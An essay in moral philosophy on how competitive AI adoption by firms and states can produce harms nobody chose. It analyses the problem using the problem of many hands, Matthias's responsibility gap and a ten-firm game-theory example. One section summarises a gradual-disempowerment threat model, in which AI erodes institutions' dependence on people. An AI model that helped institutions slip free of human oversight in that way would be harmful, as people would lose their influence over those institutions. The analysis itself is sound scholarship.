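# The problem of many hands and responsibility gaps in competitive AI adoption

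## What responsibility requires, and how competition produces outcomes nobody chose

Competitive adoption means that a company or government hands tasks or decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) at least partly because its rivals do so, or because it expects that they will. Each adopter may have good reasons for its own choice, but the combined result can still be one that none of them wanted. For instance, firms could lay off so many workers that too few customers can afford what the firms sell.

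Two ideas from moral philosophy seem to fit such results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a result to which many people contributed in different ways. The philosopher Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap" arises when a learning machine does harm and nobody controlled it well enough to be fairly held responsible. Thompson wrote about organisations and Matthias about machines. Neither wrote about competitors, but competition raises the same question of who is responsible when every firm and every state acted for its own understandable reasons and the result is bad for all of them.

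### Five senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and people who disagree about who is responsible are sometimes talking about different ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these senses of the word with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* recounts. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to accidents involving AI. In a more ordinary example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009), you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a driver tells you that he ran into it.

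The driver is causally responsible: his driving was a cause of the damage. It need not have been the only cause. If a small boy ran into the road and the driver swerved, the boy's running was a cause as well. (How to test for causes when many people contribute is a hard problem of its own.)

The driver is also answerable, meaning that you may rightly demand an explanation from him, whether or not you end up blaming him. You would probably not blame him immediately, since the crash might not have been his fault, but you could fairly criticise him if he walked off without explaining.

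Blameworthiness depends on the explanation. A person is blameworthy if he acted wrongly and has no adequate excuse. If the driver swerved to save the boy, he acted rightly. If he maintained his car conscientiously and the steering suddenly failed, he has an excuse. If he swerved to save a snail, his reason is not good enough to justify wrecking your car. Duff points out that a driver who offers a justification or an excuse still accepts that the damage is his to explain. To deny that, he would have to say that someone else was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel.

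Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it does not always depend on fault. If the driver was making deliveries and drove carelessly, his employer may have to pay for your car even though the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen. The driver had a duty to watch the road and keep his car's steering in good repair before he reached your street, and he would have had it even if he had driven past your car without hitting it.

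Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A careful driver whose steering fails has caused the damage and must answer for it, but he deserves no blame, and whether he owes compensation is a separate legal question. So even a successful argument that no firm deserves blame for the results of competitive adoption would not show that no firm has to answer for them, or that nobody had a duty to prevent them.

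### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that a person must meet two conditions, control and knowledge, to deserve moral praise or blame for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a standard account in which the relevant control includes the power to have done otherwise. The driver having a fit lacked that power. Porter and colleagues add that the person must not have acted under undue pressure or duress. This condition matters a great deal for firms and states, which often say that competition left them no choice.

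To be blameworthy under the knowledge condition, a person may need to be aware of as many as four things: what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what might follow from it, and what else they could do instead. Philosophers dispute each of the four. Suppose that John presses a button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. The usual standard for consequences is that John could reasonably have foreseen them. Some writers think he must have believed that someone might suffer exactly this kind of injury, and others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The choice between these views matters a great deal for competitive adoption, because a board of directors may have good grounds to expect a general loss without any idea what form it will take.

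Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If a conspicuous sign above the button warned that it starts the treadmill, and John did not bother to read it, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for not knowing and therefore cannot plead ignorance. A minority, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold that John is to blame for his ignorance only if it results from an earlier act that he knew was wrong, such as skipping the safety instructions while aware that he ought to read them. People are rarely careless this knowingly, so this view would excuse a great deal of everyday wrongdoing, including that of managers who never thought of the wider effects of their decisions.

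Someone who had both control and knowledge deserves blame only if they also did wrong. Porter and colleagues take this to mean that the person fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that others could reasonably expect. They apply these conditions to institutions as well as individuals, though they think an institution's agency is ultimately that of its members. They do not apply them to AI systems, which they think can carry out tasks but cannot bear moral duties.

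### How competitive adoption works

Much adoption of AI is ordinary investment, and cutting staff is not usually its main purpose. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) presents a survey of about 750 finance chiefs, conducted around the turn of 2026, in which 80 percent of firms expected to invest in AI during the year. HR Dive reported that lowering costs, including labour costs, was among the least important motives. Rivalry also plays a part. In a January 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG, chief executives in Western countries were more likely than those elsewhere to say that they invest to avoid falling behind or because they feel pressure. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

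Governments can be more open about competitive pressure. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) ordered every military department and combatant command to name, within 30 days, at least three projects that would follow quickly behind its leading AI programmes. The memorandum described military AI as a race, and Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its instruction to treat slowness as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here roughly means how well an AI system does what its users want.

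*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how many such decisions could add up to something much worse than any one of them. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have needed people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and an educated workforce has reason to run schools and grant political rights. Firms make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money to spend, and most of them have it because they can do useful work. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

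AI could gradually remove institutions' dependence on people. A firm that lets AI make faster and cheaper decisions gains an advantage, and a rival that keeps close human oversight may lose business until it relaxes that oversight. As AI takes over more of the work, workers lose wages and strikes become less effective. Tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI, and a government funded by those profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. A similar change happens in armies and police forces when AI replaces people, who can refuse an order and have sometimes overthrown the government that gave it. Each replacement reduces institutions' need for people, which is one of their reasons for serving them.

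A remedy for one problem can worsen another. If the state taxes AI companies and uses the revenue to support everyone, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from AI have the motive and the money to lobby against limits on its use.

Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that individuals and institutions following their local incentives would be enough to produce these outcomes, even if no AI system had goals of its own. This makes it hard to find a culprit, because the scenario involves no rogue machine or conspirator.

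How likely this is remains disputed. Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue and tends to listen to its citizens less because it needs little tax from them. The comparison supports only one step in the argument, because rentier states still rely on human officials and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the paper as typical of a group of gradual scenarios that have major omissions and all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts gradual delegation as one possible path but denies that dependence on AI must end in disempowerment. The loss would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

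The question of responsibility arises even before this dispute is settled, as long as separate, sensible decisions to adopt AI can together leave everyone who made them worse off. A small example shows how this can happen.

### The ten-firm example

Ten firms of equal size compete in one market. Each decides once, at the same time as the others, whether to adopt an AI system. Zero stands for a firm's position before anyone adopts.

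In the additive version, each firm that adopts gains 3, but its adoption takes 1 from each of the ten firms, including itself. If n firms adopt, an adopter ends at 3 − n and a firm that refuses ends at −n. Adopting therefore leaves a firm 2 better off than refusing, whatever the other nine do. But the other nine lose 1 each, so the ten together are 7 worse off. If all ten adopt, each ends at −7, whereas each would have stayed at 0 if all had refused.

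Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone would rather all cooperate than all refuse. The closest match in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* is the public goods game, in which each player can either contribute to a common fund or keep the money and still share in what others contribute. In AI adoption, refusing to adopt corresponds to contributing to the fund.

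The numbers are invented, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives the same structure from a model of layoffs. When a firm automates a task, it saves s, but the sector loses ℓ in sales because the laid-off worker, who is also a customer, spends less. With N equal firms, the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore gains from automating whenever s is larger than ℓ/N, but the firms gain jointly only when s is larger than ℓ. If s is 3, ℓ is 10 and N is 10, and the cost of fitting AI into the business is left out, the model matches the additive version exactly.

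The number of competitors also matters in their model. If only three firms shared the same loss of 10, each would bear 3.33 of the loss from its own automation, more than the 3 it would gain, so none would automate. A monopolist would bear the whole loss. Talking does not help the ten firms, because each would still gain by automating even if they all agreed that restraint would be better.

This result is theoretical, and its direction depends on what happens to the workers. If they soon found better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, each firm would capture only part of that benefit, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this possibility but think it unlikely for now, because workers in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

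Some harms build up unevenly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a dependence that grows through small decisions, each of which saves time or money, until people have lost the skills they would need to take over again and switching the systems off would cost too much. The threshold version of the example follows this pattern. Each adopter again gains 3, and nothing bad happens while five or fewer firms adopt. Once six or more adopt, the staff and suppliers needed to go back are no longer available, and every firm loses 7, whether or not it adopted.

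| Firms adopting | Additive: adopter | Additive: refuser | Threshold: adopter | Threshold: refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −4 | −7 |
| 7 | −4 | −7 | −4 | −7 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −4 | −7 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −4 | – |

If all ten firms adopt in the threshold version, each ends at −4. A firm that alone refused would have ended at −7, because the other nine adoptions would still have destroyed the staff and suppliers. So no firm has reason to regret its own choice, and no single refusal would have prevented the loss. An outcome is stable if no firm can do better by changing only its own choice, and universal adoption is stable in both versions.

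The threshold version has another stable outcome, with exactly five adopters, because no firm would gain by switching. An adopter that refused instead would fall from 3 to 0, and a refuser that adopted would become the sixth adopter and fall from 0 to −4. No number besides five and ten is stable. With four or fewer adopters, a refuser would gain 3 by adopting. With six, an adopter would do better to refuse (0 instead of −4), and with seven, eight or nine, a refuser would do better to adopt (−4 instead of −7). Every firm is also far better off with five adopters than with ten, since adopters get 3 and refusers get 0, instead of −4 for everyone.

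The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses a game with the same structure, called the voter's dilemma. Supporters of a candidate each want to win without the trouble of voting, and the best they can do is to send exactly as many voters as they need. But a voter rarely knows how many others will turn out, and may reason that one more vote is either useless or unnecessary. Firms face the same difficulty. A firm always gains 3 by adopting, and loses 7 by doing so only if exactly five of the other nine adopt. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the firm puts the chance of exactly five at more than three in seven, or about 43 percent. If each rival adopts independently and with the same probability, that chance never rises above about 26 percent. A firm that knows no more than this about its rivals will adopt, and so will the other nine.

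An agreement could help more here than in the additive version. If the ten firms agreed on which five would adopt, and each trusted the others to comply, none would gain by breaking the agreement. They would still have to decide who gets the 3 and who gets nothing.

In both versions the firms know the payoffs and each is free to refuse, so none can be excused by ignorance or by lack of control over its own decision. But the versions differ in how much control a firm has over the result. In the additive version, a firm that refuses spares each of its nine rivals a loss of 1, whatever they do. In the threshold version, when all ten firms adopt, one firm's refusal would not have reduced anyone's loss. If exactly six had adopted, any one of the six could have prevented the whole loss by refusing.

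Real firms differ in size, unlike the ten in the example, and one very large company might cross the threshold by itself. Real firms also choose repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals do, whereas these ten choose once. The ten know exactly what is at stake, which no real company or government does. The example counts no benefit to customers, though cheaper or better products might be worth more than the firms lose. It also counts only losses to the ten firms, each of which had a choice. People who lose their jobs, or who live under a government that no longer needs them, had no such choice, so a firm cannot answer their complaint, as it fairly could a rival's, by pointing out that they did the same thing.

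## The problem of many hands, inside organisations and among rivals

Thompson pointed out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that a modern state's policies are the work of many officials, whereas philosophers writing about political ethics in the 1970s had tended to picture one official making a hard choice and carrying it out alone. In a modern state, one official drafts a policy, another supplies the figures, several more amend it, a minister signs it and a local office carries it out. If the policy turns out badly, even someone who knew everything these people did might struggle to say which of them is responsible.

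A common response is to blame the person at the top. Thompson calls this the hierarchical model and thinks it distorts responsibility, because it assigns blame by rank rather than by what a person did and knew. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes the ritual in which a leader announces that he takes full responsibility. The leader usually suffers little and may even gain by looking brave, while the search for others at fault often stops.

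Blaming the whole organisation is easier to defend. An organisation can pay compensation and change its procedures, which few of its members could do alone, and blaming it seems to avoid unfairness to any one of them. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that if we blame only the organisation, we have to treat all its members alike. The official who buried a warning gets the same blame, or the same pardon, as the one who tried to pass it on. People who expect this have less reason to take care. Individuals also bear many of the consequences when an organisation is blamed, and they have to carry out any reforms. Thompson does not oppose fining or condemning organisations as well, and he thinks we can do both without first settling whether an organisation is a moral agent.

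### Thompson's two criteria

Thompson's own answer is to hold people personally responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Much the same conditions determine whether a driver is responsible for running into your car, but they are harder to apply when hundreds of people had a part in what happened.

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. A person who meets this test is one cause among many, and not necessarily the main cause or responsible for the whole outcome. We usually single out a cause as especially important based on what we had a right to expect of people. For example, the crew on an oil rig may have contributed more to a spill than an executive at head office. But if the executive neglected a duty to oversee the crew, Thompson thinks we can fairly call that neglect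 one of the most important causes.

The test is too strict when more people acted than the outcome required. Each of them could say that the others would have brought it about anyway, and if this excused one of them, it would excuse them all. Thompson therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other actions that were enough to produce the outcome.

Whether we can hold particular people responsible depends partly on how we describe the outcome. Perhaps nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm from the spill", but a few identifiable people failed to take the usual safety precautions when they drilled the well. Thompson wants us to specify what people are responsible for as precisely as we specify who is responsible. The outcomes can include an organisation's lasting habits as well as single events.

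Thompson's other criterion, which he calls volitional, is that the person could have acted otherwise. An official who had only bad options is still responsible for choosing among them, though less so than one who ignored a good option. Thompson adds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a correspondingly larger share of compensation (*The Problem of Many Hands*, 2004, a reprint of the 1980 article).

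### The harm left over

Thompson thinks these criteria would let us hold many more individuals responsible than investigators usually do. But in both 2014 and 2017 he concedes that this has a limit, because each mistake behind an oil spill or a financial crisis looks small beside the damage. After we have blamed everyone who deserves it, he writes, the harm still exceeds "even the collective sum of the actions of individuals".

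Perhaps nobody has to be responsible for this remainder. Small faults often do great harm. If a driver glances at his phone and kills a whole family, nobody assumes that someone else must also be to blame just because the harm is so much greater than the fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, there is never a fixed amount of responsibility to divide up.

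Philosophers who accept this still disagree about how much blame each participant deserves. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, Michael Zimmerman holds each of them fully responsible, however many took part. Joel Feinberg and Larry May would assign blame according to how much each person contributed, so the leaders of a looting mob deserve more than someone who spent most of the riot at its edge. On both views, the harm can be far greater than any one person's fault even when nobody has escaped the blame they deserved.

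Thompson's concession still matters in practice because, however thoroughly we blame and punish individuals, we may not be able to compensate the victims or prevent the next disaster. He therefore turns to duties assigned to specific people in advance.

### Responsible groups without responsible members

Later writers defined the problem of many hands more narrowly. In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, as reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and others say the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any individual in it.

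Thompson described the problem of many hands as a difficulty in saying who is responsible, and he thought careful work could often overcome it. Under the newer definition from van de Poel and his co-authors, the problem arises when a collective is responsible but no individual in it is, so careful work could at best confirm that no individual is responsible. If ten rivals produced a loss for which no rival and no group of them was responsible, Thompson's difficulty would be at its worst, but the case would not meet the newer definition.

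Their main example is climate change, to which nearly everyone contributes a little. Piazza (2021), in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, analyses this example using three conditions that van de Poel sets for a responsibility to prevent harm. The agent must be capable of acting morally, must be able to affect the outcome, and must do wrong by bringing it about.

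On Piazza's account, an ordinary person is capable of acting morally but fails the other two conditions. One person who stops driving does not prevent climate change, and unless others promise to do the same, the sacrifice may only benefit people with fewer scruples. Piazza also follows Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that one person's emissions are not wrong, because they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm and the person does not intend it. But humanity as a whole could prevent climate change and is to blame if it does not.

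Piazza says humanity meets the first condition only "as long as" it achieves some form of coordinated agency. Humanity has achieved little coordination so far, and it is odd to blame it for failing to act if it could act only after organising itself. The argument about individuals is also controversial. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist (2013), in *Risk and Responsibility*, report that some philosophers blame individuals for climate change, while others blame only governments. Nihlén Fahlquist thinks individuals have a duty to help from now on but are not to blame for how the problem arose.

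In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by using more of it. Piazza argues that every such tragedy is also a problem of many hands, a claim that would cover competitive adoption. The additive version of the ten-firm example has the same structure, since each firm keeps the gain from adopting and shares the loss with the other nine.

But Piazza's argument works best when each contribution is tiny. A driver is one of a billion or so, whereas each of the ten firms does a tenth of the damage. By refusing, a firm would give up 2 and spare its rivals a combined loss of 9, so it cannot plausibly say that its choice made no difference. A firm in the threshold version could say so if all the others had adopted, and Piazza's argument fits that case much better.

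Even if nobody is to blame, someone may have a duty to act. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist describe several ways of dividing such duties over climate change. Those who polluted could pay for the damage, developed countries could do more because they have emitted more, or the duty could fall most heavily on whoever has the most resources. For ten equal firms that all adopted, all three principles divide the duty equally. They could easily conflict in a real market, because a firm that adopted early and did a lot of harm might since have lost most of its money.

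Philip Pettit's argument that groups can be responsible does not depend on each member's contribution being small. In an example that van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist retell, three employees must decide whether their company should install a safety device that would mean a pay cut for all three. They agree to install it only if there is a serious danger, the device works, and the pay cut is bearable, and they decide each of these questions by majority vote.

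| | Serious danger? | Does it work? | Bearable cost? | Own view on installing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three conditions win a majority, so the company installs the device and cuts everyone's pay, although all three employees thought it should not. Pettit concludes that the group is responsible for the decision, but none of the employees is.

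The same thing could happen when a company adopts AI. Suppose three directors agree to adopt a system only if it is reliable, it saves money, and staff could take over if it failed. If each director doubts a different condition, the company will adopt a system that every director thinks it should reject.

Pettit's conclusion has critics, including Frank Hindriks and Seumas Miller. One reason to doubt it is that the directors chose this way of deciding, can see where the votes are leading, and could each ask for a direct vote on the system, which would go three to nil against it. If they notice the problem and let the decision stand, it is hard to see why they should escape responsibility. Pettit's argument is more convincing when the votes happen months apart, or in different committees, and nobody puts the answers together until it is too late.

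Unlike Pettit's employees, the ten firms have no procedure that turns their separate choices into a group decision, so there is less reason to think that the group is responsible. Every firm also chose to adopt, whereas every employee opposed the device, so there is less reason to excuse the individual firms.

### From one organisation to a market

Thompson looked beyond single organisations. He discussed the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, in which BP, Halliburton and Transocean all made mistakes, and the financial crisis that began in 2007, in which credit-rating agencies were afraid of losing clients. But public agencies were supposed to oversee the drilling and the financial markets, so Thompson could still ask which overseers had failed or were missing. Competitive adoption can lack several things he could rely on.

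Someone in an organisation usually has the authority to make the others stop. A chief executive can cancel an AI project even if every department wants it, but none of the ten firms can give orders to the other nine. A government might be able to order all ten to stop, but rival governments have no such authority above them.

Organisations also give people roles. The oil executive's neglect counted as an important cause because overseeing the crew was part of his job. No firm has the job of monitoring how much AI its whole industry adopts, so no firm is neglecting its job when the industry adopts too much. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist borrow a distinction from the sociologist Raymond Boudon between systems in which roles constrain what people do and systems in which people merely depend on one another to reach their goals. Boudon's standard example of a system without roles is the free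 market, and he thought unintended results were much more common in such systems.

Officials who work on a policy usually share an aim, at least on paper, and we can judge their actions by whether they served it. Rivals share no such aim, since each of the ten firms wants customers that the others also want and would be glad if the others did not adopt AI.

Finally, the two cases differ in the records they leave. An investigator who wants to know why a ministry approved something can read its memos and interview its staff. Each of the ten firms may keep equally good records of its own decision, but there is no record of an industry decision that all ten would adopt, because the firms never made one together.

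Inside one firm, an engineer may have tested the AI system, a finance director estimated the savings, a manager dismissed the staff who used to check the work, and the board approved it all. This is the problem of many hands as Thompson first described it, and his criteria apply with little change. The people who developed and sold the system add more hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap for AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of collectives.

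In a market, the many hands are whole firms. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist point out that the problem of many hands can mean either that we do not know who did something or that we cannot find anyone whom it would be fair to hold responsible. Not knowing who acted is often a large part of the problem inside a firm, but it may be a small part in a market, because companies tend to announce that they are adopting AI. Block's layoffs, for instance, were public, but it is unclear how far Block would be responsible for a fall in spending across the economy if thousands of other companies also laid off workers.

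Assigning responsibility at one level does not settle it at the other. Investigators might identify who made each of the ten firms adopt AI and still not know how to divide responsibility for the combined loss among the firms. Or they might decide that each firm is responsible for a tenth of the loss and not know whom to blame within any of them.

Thompson's criteria can also help assign responsibility between firms. Each of the ten firms could have refused to adopt. In the additive version, each adoption causes a loss of 1 to every other firm. In the threshold version, six adoptions are enough to cause the loss, so when all ten firms adopt, each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Under Thompson's looser test, the firm still counts as a cause, because its adoption would have been necessary if only five of the others had adopted.

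The criteria are less useful for deciding how much of the loss each firm is responsible for. The additive version leaves no remainder like the one that troubled Thompson, because each adoption causes the other nine firms a combined loss of 9, and the ten adoptions together account for the full loss of 90 that the firms cause one another.

In the threshold version, we can again add up how much of the loss each adopter could have prevented by refusing. When all ten adopt, the firms lose 70 in total, not counting their gains, but no firm could have prevented any of it alone, so the amounts add up to zero. When exactly six adopt, the total loss is still 70, but each of the six could have prevented all of it, so the amounts add up to 420. We should therefore not expect the firms' separate contributions to add up to the harm, or infer that some other agent must be responsible for the difference.

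### Can only group agents be responsible?

If the ten firms' separate shares do not account for the loss, perhaps the firms are responsible for it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports that nearly everyone who writes on the subject accepts collective responsibility if it is just the sum of what individuals are responsible for. The dispute is about whether a group can be responsible in a way that goes beyond its members' contributions. According to *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019), many writers think this kind of responsibility requires the group itself to be an agent.

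Peter French's distinction between aggregates and conglomerates explains why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a crowd at a car accident as an example of an aggregate. People come and go, and if the crowd does something wrong, the blame falls on its members as individuals. A company or a university is a conglomerate. It has procedures for making decisions, and it remains the same organisation when its members change. French thinks a conglomerate can itself be responsible, and that this responsibility does not divide among its members.

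By this standard each of the ten firms can be responsible, but not the ten as a group, because they have no way to consider the loss together, decide to avoid it, and act on the decision. Blaming the market also lacks the practical advantages of blaming an organisation, since a market has no bank account from which to compensate anyone and no board to reform it.

One could object that this makes responsibility depend too much on legal form. Suppose the ten firms were divisions of one company, which adopted the same AI systems in all ten. The laid-off workers would be no worse off than if the firms were separate, but the company would be responsible for the whole loss. It seems, then, that the firms can avoid collective responsibility simply by staying separate.

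The objection leaves out the control that a merger would create. The single company could prevent the whole loss with one decision, and it would have good reason to, because in the additive version it would gain 30 from adopting and lose 100. Each separate firm controls only its own adoption, so it is reasonable to hold the single company responsible for more. But the objection has some force if the firms could easily have organised themselves and chose not to, perhaps to avoid responsibility for the result.

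### Held on failing to organise

In a 1970 paper, Virginia Held argued that a group can be responsible for failing to adopt a method of deciding what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one of her examples, in which three pedestrians, strangers to each other, find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a badly bleeding leg that needs a tourniquet. They cannot agree on what to do first or how to organise themselves, so they do nothing. Held concludes that they are responsible, as a group, for not adopting a way to decide.

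Van de Poel and his co-authors similarly describe "occasional collections", which have no collective aim but could reasonably be expected to form an organised group or act jointly to prevent harm or do good. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their case study is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands that involved individual farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community. None of these was in charge of all the others, and their interests differed, so they resemble firms in a market more than Held's pedestrians do.

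How much we can expect of the ten firms depends on what they would need in order to organise. In the threshold version, an agreement on which five will adopt could hold on trust alone, so we can fairly ask why they did not try to reach one. In the additive version, they would also need a way to punish firms that cheat, and perhaps a government's help, which is much more to expect.

Real industries also differ in how able they are to organise. Larry May uses the term "putative group" for an unorganised collection that has the leadership and solidarity it would need to organise. An industry whose chief executives already meet in a trade association is closer to being a putative group than thousands of small businesses that have never heard of one another.

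Held's critics doubt that the group bears any responsibility beyond that of its members. If one of the ten firms proposed an agreement and the other nine ignored it, we would blame only the nine, each for ignoring the proposal. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues along these lines that when a random collection of people is responsible for failing to act, each member is responsible for failing to do their part, and once we have blamed them all, there is nothing else to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection about the three pedestrians, and adds that the injured man needed one sensible person to take charge more than he needed a method of deciding.

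This seems right, but it leaves open what each member is to blame for. *Being implicated* changes Held's example so that three passers-by, unaware of one another, all hear a trapped man calling and walk on because the site looks dirty and the weather is bad. Any two of them could have saved him, but none could have done it alone. It seems fitting to be indignant with all three over his death, and not merely over their indifference, even though no one person's failure to act explains his death.

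When all ten firms adopt in the threshold version, they are in a similar position to the passers-by, because one refusal would have changed nothing but five would have prevented the loss. If the comparison holds, we can blame each firm for the loss itself without treating the ten as a single agent. But the passers-by had only trivial reasons for walking on, whereas a firm that refused alone would have ended at −7 instead of −4. Whether that difference is a good enough reason to adopt is a question about excuses.

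A related dispute about climate change concerns what an unorganised group should do. Elizabeth Cripps regards everyone who emits greenhouse gases as weakly collectively responsible for the harm, and infers that they have a duty to act together. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, accepts this responsibility but argues that it gives each person a duty to cut their own emissions.

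For the ten firms, the better answer depends on how the harm builds up. Placani's conclusion fits the additive version well, because a firm that holds back alone does some good. In the threshold version, holding back alone may help nobody, so trying to arrange an agreement makes more sense, although competition law may forbid some agreements between rivals.

### Kutz on taking part

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint act are accountable for what the group does, even if their own contributions made no difference. One of Kutz's main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned just the same if any one of them had been absent. Each airman could therefore say that he had changed nothing. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable because he intended to do his part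 in a raid that they carried out together.

This works well inside a firm. A manager who helps replace the customer service department with AI intends to contribute to a project she shares with her colleagues. She is accountable for what they do together, even if somebody else would have done her job just as well.

The ten firms have no such project. A firm that adopts AI does not intend to do its part in a market-wide adoption, and it would do better if its rivals stayed out. Rivals can share an activity, as two chess players do even though each intends to win, but chess players need each other to play. A firm can gain from adopting AI even if its rivals do not adopt it, or if it has no rivals. On Kutz's account, then, the ten firms are not complicit in the loss they jointly cause.

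The trouble with this result is that it excuses firms that knew exactly what would happen. All ten know the payoffs, and each adopts expecting the others to do the same. It seems arbitrary that an airman whose bombs made no difference should be accountable for the destruction of a city, while a firm that knowingly costs its rivals 9 is not accountable for any part of the total, merely because it would have preferred to be the only adopter. Kutz recognises the difficulty and treats pollution by many separate drivers as a hard case for his theory. A defender can reply that complicity is only one ground of accountability and that each firm must still answer for the harm it does itself. This reply is good in the additive version, where each firm's own harm is easy to identify, but weaker in the threshold version.

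But rivals sometimes act together. If the ten firms paid for a joint campaign against limits on AI, each would intend to do its part. Kutz could then hold each of them accountable for what the campaign achieved, including a firm whose money had made no difference.

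## The responsibility gap for learning machines

When many people contribute to a harm, the problem is how to divide responsibility among them, even though each may know what their own part does. Matthias described a problem that can arise with only one or two people, when they build or operate a machine that learns and it does harm they could not have foreseen.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the familiar condition that responsibility requires control, and he counts knowledge of the relevant facts as part of control. He applies this condition to both moral responsibility and legal liability, and seldom separates the two.

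He thinks the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the operator. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict the results, and she accepts responsibility for them by switching the machine on. If the machine does something the manual does not provide for, she has lost control of it and the maker is responsible. The manual can be unwritten, like the common understanding of how a candle works. If you burn down your house while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is, because that understanding does not include explosions.

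Matthias does not believe that every accident must have a culprit. He imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for this loss and society bears the cost.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. The maker cannot describe behaviour that the machine has yet to learn, so the operator cannot read about it in the manual. Suppose the Mars vehicle steers itself and remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, it does so without an order from the operator. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias concludes that such machines create a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control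 over the machine to be responsible for what it does and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible anyway.

He thinks programmers have lost control gradually. A programmer who writes every instruction herself can find and correct any error. If she trains a neural network, it stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers she cannot read, so she can only test how it behaves. If the network also learns by trial and error while people are using it, her tests go out of date. And if she lets a program write other programs and keep the most successful, she has not even written the software that people use.

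### The lift and the cancer classifier

One of Matthias's main examples is an adaptive lift, which learns how people move around an office building and tries to reduce their waiting times. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, idle lifts should learn to wait there, and stop when the conference ends. They can learn this only by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

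Matthias does not think that statistics help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run very close to their best performance does not rule out errors. But people can be to blame for a harm without knowing when or to whom it will happen. A manufacturer that knows its lifts will occasionally strand somebody could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. If it neglected to do so, the executive can blame the manufacturer. Matthias allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but it may be the most important one for the executive.

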